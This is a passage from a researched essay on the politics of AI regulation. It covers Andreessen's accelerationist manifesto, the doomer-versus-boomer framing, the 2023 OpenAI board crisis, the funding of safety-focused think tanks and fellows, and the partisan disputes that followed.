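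Andreessen's most serious argument against regulation was that some of the people asking for it stood to profit. He borrowed an economists' account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, in which "Baptists" sincerely believed that the ban would save society, while "bootleggers" made fortunes selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he argued, sincere believers in existential risk were giving cover to company heads who wanted licensing rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. Altman's Senate testimony gives this some support, since he asked for licensing while admitting that it could favour companies as large as his.

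The argument also applies to Andreessen. His firm invests in AI start-ups, which stand to gain from light regulation, just as OpenAI might gain from licensing. These financial interests are a reason to check the reasoning on both sides, but they do not make it wrong.

Andreessen's reply to the fear of extinction is weaker. Most people who fear extinction worry that a highly capable system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and push people aside along the way, which it could do without coming alive or having evolved drives. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, also noted that it is inconsistent to promise infinitely patient and compassionate AI tutors, then dismiss the danger by saying that AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs himself saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

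*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, made AI part of a general theory of progress. Andreessen argued that economic growth has three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He thought only technology could keep growth going, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. Without growth, he argued, societies fight over what they have and eventually collapse. He thought AI mattered most because it could help to solve every other problem.

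In the next section, "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a sixty-year campaign against technology under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He adds that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. His list of enemies also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which Hawley and Marcus had warned against while arguing for AI rules. Near the end he asks whether readers want to build a world of "fear, guilt, and resentment" or one of "ambition, abundance, and adventure". In place of references, the manifesto has a list of "patron saints" that begins with the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

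In the best-known passage, Andreessen says he expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He argues that any slowdown would therefore let people die who could have lived, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

This argument depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-month pause would delay that benefit by six months, the pause would lead to about 3 million more deaths. But the world has about 8 billion people, so if the pause also lowered the probability of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, it would save about 3.2 million lives on average. Andreessen thinks a pause would not reduce the risk at all, and Yudkowsky thinks the risk is enormous, so they could reach opposite conclusions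 even if they agreed completely on the value of a life.

The benefits lost to a pause would also depend on which systems it stopped. The Future of Life Institute's proposal covered only new models more powerful than GPT-4, so work on many medical systems could have continued. Even Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology.

### Doomers, decels and p(doom)

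In his June essay, Andreessen applied the word "doomer" to people who fear extinction, but also to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation and people who expect AI to destroy jobs. Fortune (2023) repeated the word in quotation marks the next day when it described his attack on "doomer" myths, and it listed the supposed danger of hate speech and misinformation as one of those myths.

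Andreessen also stretched the term "AI alignment", which researchers mostly use for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. He wrote that it had become the term used by people worried about social harm, and asked whose values AI would follow. He then compared the issue to disputes over what social media companies should remove, and warned of "thought police", coastal elites and "partisan social engineers".

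This comparison could matter because Republicans and Democrats were already fighting about social media moderation when Andreessen wrote. Jacobson and colleagues' account of partisan triggers suggests that a conservative with no opinion about superhuman AI could recognise the argument about censorship and infer which side to take on AI. But Andreessen did not name a party, and in the manifesto he wrote that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing.

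On X, supporters of acceleration, including Andreessen, identified themselves by adding "e/acc" to their names or biographies. They called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for "decelerationists". A writer for 404 Media who criticised the manifesto expected to be called a decel despite liking technology. Few people called themselves doomers, because the word implies despair and most of those given the label were calling for action that they thought could prevent disaster.

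The expression "p(doom)", meaning the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, spread from online discussions of AI risk into the wider technology industry. Giving a number can make vague fears easier to compare, but people who give the same number may have very different views. One person's 10% may refer to extinction this century and another's to a permanent loss of human control within a decade. The number also depends on what a person expects governments to do. Someone confident that strict rules will prevent disaster may give a low figure and still want those rules.

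### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Over the next few days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

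Several publicly known facts suggested a fight over safety. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. Two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. A third, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was leading research on controlling superhuman AI. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as temporary chief executive, had publicly favoured slowing AI development.

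Journalists used these facts to explain what the directors had left unexplained. The Economist presented the crisis as part of a wider split between "doomers", who feared that AI could destroy humanity, and "boomers", who wanted faster progress. In its account, the doomers had removed Altman and lost, and the boomers now controlled the most important AI company. This framing made an obscure disagreement among six directors easy for readers to follow as a contest between two sides.

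But even that week there was evidence against this explanation. An OpenAI executive told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices, and Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. The investigators did not find that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had caused it. However, OpenAI's new board had commissioned the investigation, and the company did not publish the full report.

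Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release or about his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

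Safety was therefore part of the dispute. Directors of a company building potentially dangerous technology need accurate information about its precautions, and at least one believed she had not received it. But a director could object to being misled whatever she thought of AI's risks and benefits. The employees also had reasons to back Altman that had little to do with accelerationism. Many admired him, and an upcoming sale of their shares depended on the company's survival.

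The doomers-and-boomers account appeared in print within days, but most of the evidence against it took months or years to appear. People who formed their view of AI politics that week probably concluded that there were two camps.

### More than two positions

In a New York Times essay of September 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders described three factions rather than two. Doomsayers worried about future catastrophe, reformers about harm AI was already doing, and warriors about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders warned that people in all three factions could use the danger they emphasised to gain power and resources.

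Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, replied to Andreessen that November. He agreed that technology had usually improved people's lives and that delaying it did harm. But he thought superhuman AI differed from earlier inventions because it could displace humanity as the most capable species. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defence. It called for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, and for more caution about technologies that favour attackers or concentrate power.

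Marcus, who had argued for an AI agency at the Senate hearing, also objected to one side claiming the word "optimist". In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* he pointed out that he had founded two AI companies and was optimistic about technology in the long term, but thought people had to work on the risks to get the benefits. Fortune (2023) found the manifesto full of straw men but conceded that a few people were entirely negative about generative AI. Its example was Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, whose objections concerned Big Tech rather than extinction.

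The national security argument can combine both camps' concerns. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, but also asked whether people would destroy themselves on the way. A reader could take this as a reason to speed up, to spend more on safety, or to do both.

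The debate seems simpler than it is, largely because people treat two questions as one: whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether to build advanced AI faster. People have given every combination of answers. For example, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study technology's effects on marginalised communities, is sceptical of both extinction risk and rapid development.

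| | Is AI catastrophe a serious risk? | Should developers build advanced AI faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | No |
| Andreessen | No | Yes |
| Situational Awareness | Yes | Yes, to stay ahead of China |
| DAIR | No, present harms matter more | No |
| Buterin | Yes | Defensive technology first |

The two-camp picture also leaves out a long quarrel among people who want AI rules. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the stereotypes on each side. "Ethics" people supposedly care about bias, working conditions and inequality, see these as social problems and dismiss recent progress in AI as hype. "Alignment" people supposedly care about extinction and see it as a technical problem. After the pause letter, researchers in the first group complained that its signatories had drawn attention to speculative dangers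 and away from harm that companies were already doing. (The letter's own notes cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru and others that is a standard work in AI ethics.)

Bristow and colleagues find real differences behind the stereotypes. People in the alignment group usually consider uncontrollable AI much more likely. They also tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while people in the ethics group give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. But both groups want stronger oversight, don't trust companies to regulate themselves, and support many of the same policies.

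Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting into these two groups leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea carries weight because their own side would not expect it. Hawley was one when he backed AI licensing in 2023.

Campaigners were already trying to bridge the gap. In October 2023, nine days after Andreessen's manifesto, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a letter calling for AI licensing to address both present harms and emerging threats. The following summer, after Toner had left OpenAI's board, *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) made a fuller case for such alliances. It proposed that "doomers" and "ethicists" campaign together for AI expertise in government, better ways of measuring risk, independent audits, public records of AI incidents, company disclosure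 and clear liability for harm.

This list is easier to agree on than to carry out. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes different skills from checking hiring software for racial bias, and a small budget may not pay for both. The list also leaves out a pause and the licensing of AI models, which would have been much harder to agree on.

Arnold and Toner also noticed that the groups differed politically. The ethicists' concerns about labour, race and the environment resembled the left's, while many of the people called doomers were closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to national security hawks. Fear of extinction was therefore not an obviously Democratic cause in 2024.

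### Testing the trade-off and the fork

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tried to estimate how much safety rules would hinder innovation. Two nonprofits that test AI models had budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. If OpenAI had to spend $25 million to do the same work, and training GPT-6 cost at least $25 billion, testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told the blogger that delay and complexity would matter more than the testing itself, and suggested a total of about 1%.

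These are rough guesses from a writer who favours safety rules. They concern modest testing requirements, whereas the six-month pause would have stopped the most advanced training altogether. A person can reasonably believe that one rule barely affects innovation and another would cripple it, so a general argument about safety versus innovation is hard to settle.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026, to look for the source of disagreements about AI risk. The podcast's guests include many prominent researchers and executives. The researchers used language models to break down what guests said into conclusions and premises, and to fill in premises that speakers seemed to assume. A premise could be a fact, a forecast, a definition, a belief about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The researchers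 then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to look for the basic points on which the two conflicted.

The debate about existential risk was the most polarised. When the researchers paired an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one, the two were incompatible in 82% of cases. On average, beliefs about cause and effect made up 40% of the basic disagreements in these pairs, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%.

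One pair that Koçak and colleagues describe in detail is Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers the dangers overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superhuman AI permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures and good AI systems can defend against bad ones. Much of his case depends on AI improving slowly enough for those countermeasures. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people might not be able to recover from even a single failure.

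Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the public or of people posting on X, and some came on the programme because of their strong opinions. The language models also had to infer premises that speakers left unstated, and people leave value judgements unstated more often than other premises. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which supports the extraction more than the later comparisons. According to Koçak and colleagues, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

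This result does not contradict Bristow and colleagues, who found a difference in values between people worried about present harm and people worried about extinction. Those groups disagree about which danger deserves attention first, while LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether one danger is real. Neither disagreement has much to do with the usual differences between Republicans and Democrats, although Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts could become disputes about identity.

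*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto, a 2025 text from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and DAIR's research philosophy, and finds three incompatible ideas of a good future. MIRI puts survival first. Andreessen wants growth and abundance through free markets. DAIR's researchers want communities to decide which technologies to build and to be able to refuse harmful ones.

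Oldenburg and Papyshev found what they call a "critical juncture logic" in all three texts. The writers treat the future as nearly fixed unless society adopts their remedy, whether that is an international halt, free markets or grassroots action. Any side can therefore use the civilisational-fork framing, including one that the doomers-and-boomers story leaves out. But Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one strongly worded text for each group, and manifestos tend to present dramatic choices. More cautious writers in each group might have described the future less starkly.

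### Who was listening in Washington

Some of these texts reached politicians, or at least their offices. A reporter asked about Yudkowsky's essay at a White House press briefing the day after Time published it. Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023) reported that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would host him as a star guest at his AI forum eight days after the manifesto appeared.

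Access did not necessarily bring influence. Two weeks after the manifesto, Biden signed an executive order on AI that imposed reporting duties, which Andreessen's argument gave no reason to support. Another article by the same outlet, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), judged that he had gone too far. The calls for a slowdown did not visibly drive Republicans away from regulation either. The Republican local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in the spring when the pause letter appeared were more willing to regulate AI than those surveyed a year earlier.

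The two framings were in wide use well before Congress divided, so rhetoric could have been a cause of the party split, but the timing does not show that the framings persuaded anyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev saw ideas from the manifestos in government policy but could not tell whether they had arrived through lobbying, the media or some other route. A senator who called a safety bill a threat to innovation in 2025 might have read Andreessen, heard the phrase from a lobbyist or said the same about other regulations for years.

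By August 2024 Arnold and Toner thought arguments like Andreessen's were quickly gaining ground in Washington and that Republican leaders in the Senate were embracing a hands-off approach. They were campaigning for regulation and had reason to warn of this change, but they attributed it to lobbyists as well as arguments. By then Andreessen's firm had also begun to spend money on politics.

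## Funding records and reporting on think tanks, advisers and lobbyists

Donors worried about catastrophic risk were funding AI policy work years before Andreessen's firm did. Few people outside the field paid attention until October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico published an investigation of one of the largest donors in this group. After that, politicians and journalists argued about the organisations giving advice on AI as well as the advice itself.

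### The Horizon fellows

Bordelon reported on Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Bordelon's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators Schumer had chosen to lead on AI with him, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

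The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and matches them with interested offices. Bordelon's sources feared that the fellows were steering Washington towards long-term risks such as extinction and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Several called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which invited suspicion that the companies stood to benefit.

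Open Philanthropy's grant record shows that the 2022 fellowship programme cost $2,869,940, including grants to some of the host organisations, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Ten fellows went to think tanks and five to government, two of them in the Senate. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI, and one fellow helped the health department run its free COVID test and mask scheme.

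Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it, and that the fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also pointed out that former employees of AI companies are sometimes their harshest critics.

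Horizon found other donors, but it is hard to tell how much they reduced its dependence on Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry compiled from tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $17.4 million came through three large donor-advised funds, which pass on money from donors the filings do not identify. Some of that money may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, or from people who disagree with them.

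It is harder to show that the fellows pushed extinction up the agenda than that they worked in these offices. Offices already interested in AI are the most likely to ask for a fellow. Heinrich helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before he hosted a fellow. Hawley backed the same licensing plan as Blumenthal, although Hawley's office is not among those Lazzaro lists.

The placements don't follow party lines either. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments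 about AI and against burdensome regulation.

### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation had helped write Biden's executive order on AI. RAND is a large research institute that does much of its work for the federal government. Its president, Jason Matheny, had been a technology adviser in the Biden White House until June 2022. He also served on the trust that oversees Anthropic and, for a time, on Horizon's board.

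Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, in two gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the first gift, $5.5 million in April for a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the second, $10.5 million in October. Matheny divided it among the same kinds of work, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

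Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later set out Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny, which the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). Bordelon had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which made developers of powerful models report to the government. A RAND spokesperson acknowledged a smaller contribution, describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week.

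Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This overlap would be expected if RAND had shaped the order, but Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed it, when drafting was probably well advanced, and he may have recommended measures he knew officials were already considering.

The October gift came in the same month as the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have paid for some staff time, but neither grant record mentions the order.

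### Evidence that would show influence

A grant can explain how an expert came to be in an office or a meeting, but it does not show that the expert changed what officials wrote there. It also does not show that the money changed the expert's advice, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

Successive drafts would be much better evidence. If a reporting rule was missing from the White House's draft, appeared in RAND's and stayed in the signed order, RAND changed the text. To connect the change to Open Philanthropy, an investigator would also need a message asking for the rule, or signs that RAND took up the idea only after it received the money. Bordelon's report of written drafts makes RAND the best-supported case of influence on a text, but it doesn't establish whether the donor played a part.

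Where drafts are missing, a researcher could check whether senators who hosted fellows changed their bills or speeches more than similar senators who did not. One possible case is Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced AI chips. Many effective altruists favour restricting chip exports to China, but so do many Republicans who worry about China's army. Banks's office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether its fellow had worked on the bill.

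A case from the Biden White House shows how easily funding links can mislead. In 2021 Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported these links from documents obtained under freedom of information law. The documents also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so the donor was not paying for his work in the White House. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House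 staff.

Buchanan's appointment and many like it were made under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Other technology donors had used the law before the dispute over AI safety began. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, criticised the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an investor in AI companies, for indirectly paying science staff in the Biden White House. Government auditors found that year that nobody kept complete records of how often agencies used the law, as Axios noted, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety donors used it more than anyone else.

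At first, members of both parties had doubts about the safety organisations. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about how its new AI Safety Institute would fund research. The signatories included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The six complained that findings in AI safety often referred only to one another and escaped rigorous criticism, according to *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, a summary by COSSA, an association of social science organisations.

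### Little Tech

On the same day, Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, announced that their firm would enter politics. Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, called the firm's founders "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would support any candidate in favour of an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He accepted that AI had to comply with the law, but he did not want governments to regulate "math, FLOPs" or research methods. Biden's order, signed six weeks earlier, had set its reporting threshold in FLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations.

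Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named this programme the following July in *The Little Tech Agenda*, using "Little Tech" to mean start-ups as opposed to established companies such as Google and Microsoft. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party.

AI was one of six complaints in the agenda. The others concerned cryptocurrency, access to banks, limits on selling start-ups to large companies, government purchasing and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they thought would kill venture capital. Later that month both men announced their support for Donald Trump. They had reasons unrelated to AI safety to oppose the Biden administration, so their support is weak evidence that AI rules alone drove investors towards the Republicans.

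### Do safety rules protect big companies?

The agenda's case against AI rules rests on regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Andreessen made the same point in 2023 when he compared supporters of AI regulation to Baptists and bootleggers. The fuller argument begins with the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed because a small developer needs lawyers, tests and reports just as a large one does. If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion loses 0.02% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million loses 40%.

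An established company may therefore benefit from a rule that hurts its competitors more. This gives it a motive to ask for regulation, and it has the lobbyists to shape the details. Andreessen and Horowitz describe successful companies that "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They expect the loss of competition to slow productivity and economic growth, until politics becomes a fight over who gets what. On this view, a safety rule can do harm even if everyone who voted for it was sincere.

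The usual reply is that a rule can exempt small companies. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of that size would take one chip about 70 million hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, and a company that can pay that can also afford to write the required report.

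But the exemption has gaps. The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so training a model that reached it might cost only $140,000, and a small biotechnology company could easily do so. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller developers over time unless officials raise it. Start-ups that never train a large model may depend on one that a bigger company gives away, and a strict rule might stop that company from releasing it. The Blumenthal-Hawley plan was more vulnerable to the argument than Biden's order because it would have required licences for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which some small companies work on.

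If safety rules mainly protected large companies, as the capture argument holds, those companies should have lobbied for them. Altman did ask for licensing in 2023, but IBM opposed a new agency at the same hearing. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied for safety rules, accused the big companies of trying to block every mandatory safeguard in its statement *AI’s Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, and several of them opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The capture argument is strongest against rules with high fixed costs and no good exemption, and much weaker as a reason to reject AI rules in general.

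### Think tanks and their backers

By 2024 at least three groups of policy organisations were competing for officials' attention. The first group worried about catastrophic risk and relied heavily on a few donors. CSET and RAND mostly did research and also worked on competition with China. The Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute campaigned openly for binding rules. Vitalik Buterin gave the institute a very large sum in cryptocurrency in 2021.

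The free-market organisations wanted governments to let people develop AI without asking permission and to punish actual harm under existing laws. They included the R Street Institute, whose donors have included Google, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which Koch family foundations have long supported. Americans for Prosperity, an activist group that the Koch brothers founded, attacked Biden's order as overreach. The newer Abundance Institute held similar views.

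Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson, who later led the Abundance Institute's work on AI, warned against rules on "algorithmic fairness" in a paper in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cruz cited the paper in one of his letters. The timing suggests that these groups' views about government, rather than persuasion by Andreessen, explain their position, although companies and wealthy donors helped them spread it.

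Other conservatives distrusted the industry. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and childhood, came to AI through its campaign to restrict children's use of social media and pornography. American Compass wanted technology to strengthen workers' position. Its donors include the Hewlett Foundation, which usually supports more left-leaning causes. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher writing in UnHerd, placed American Compass in a populist faction that had a large audience but little presence in formal policymaking. He thought the accelerationists and the more aggressive China hawks had the most influence in the Trump administration, and that effective altruists now had very little.

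The clearest changes were in alliances and priorities. Andreessen's firm went from avoiding politics to spending heavily on it. The Institute for Family Studies, which had focused on social media, campaigned in 2025 against a federal attempt to block state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, later joined a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed, though they did not necessarily share the institute's most extreme fears. None of these organisations fits neatly into the safety-versus-innovation framing, since a family group can oppose an AI company without caring about extinction or wanting slower progress in medicine.

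### The funding story becomes partisan

Conservative media soon added a partisan label to Bordelon's findings. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Horizon as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. In April 2024 The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, attacked the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a post at NIST. It said effective altruists were infiltrating the government and accused Moskovitz of "pay for play" because he had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to elect him. It also reported that Christiano saw a "50/50" chance of AI killing everyone. He had given a figure close to that for a wider range of disasters, and had put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at about 20%.

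The partisan account had some basis, since the largest donor to AI safety was also a major donor to Democrats, but it left out the Republican senators who had welcomed the fellows.

In July 2024 Cruz followed up the story by officially asking four federal agencies for details of staff whom outside organisations had lent them to work on Biden's order. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited Bordelon and argued that large AI companies were using such staff to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". He was making Andreessen and Horowitz's capture argument, with the fellows as the means of capture.

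The critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that the fellows' interest in extinction risk would spare the companies from regulation, while Cruz thought it would bring regulation that the companies wanted. Both accusations relied on the same list of grants, which suggests that the grants alone establish little.

Cruz's September letter to RAND added a third accusation, censorship. He described section 4 of the order as a plan "to control speech", referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and connected RAND's work on AI to its earlier research on misinformation. Section 4 did include a plan for labelling AI-generated material, but its reporting rules concerned dangerous capabilities, not speech. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong, although Moskovitz did hold a stake in Anthropic. (He moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about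 $500 million, to his charity in 2025.)

The accusation of censorship probably mattered more to most Republicans than the grants did. It could act as one of the partisan triggers Jacobson and colleagues describe, as could Andreessen's comparison of AI alignment to social media moderation. Cruz sent the letter less than two months before the presidential election, and throughout it he linked the order to Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate.

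After the election Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, for failing to register as a foreign agent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he thought the centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. His one piece of textual evidence was that a draft NIST guideline on the misuse of powerful models cited the centre several times. The citations show that the drafters used the centre's research, but not that a foreign government was behind it.

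In 2025, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which he called a "woke AI nonprofit". The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* objected to the forum's role in creating a Texas AI bill sponsored by a Republican, Giovanni Capriglione. By then, such accusations extended well beyond effective altruists and concerns about human extinction.

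### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the broadest version of the charge in November 2025, when he wrote on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid for propaganda. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces Sacks's evidence to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media who had spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk.

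Weiss-Blatt found hundreds of such groups. She attributed more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, but also Buterin, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She concluded that the network was created from the top down and was not a grassroots movement. Her findings are useful evidence that many apparently separate groups depend on the same few people. But the $1 billion covers work to study existential risk as well as to reduce it, including technical research, so it does not measure spending on publicity.

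Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum saw those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a stronger objection when he told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise. If the donors had manufactured public distrust, the public would probably share their fears.

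Sacks also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This gap is weak evidence of propaganda, because the 2024 Ipsos survey behind those numbers found similarly low support in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where American campaign groups had far less reason to spend money. Safety groups now pay for publicity. The Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce online content about AI safety, but the institute started that programme in 2025, after the survey.

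The sums in these accusations kept growing. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network around Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That total probably includes much spending unrelated to AI, because the organisation also funds global health programmes and farm animal welfare.

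### Comparing the money

Each side can make the other look richer by choosing what to count.

| Money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2022 | Nearly $69 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Largest technology companies, 2024 | $61.5 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Center for AI Policy, December 2023 to March 2025 | $0.48 million | Federal lobbying on AI safety |
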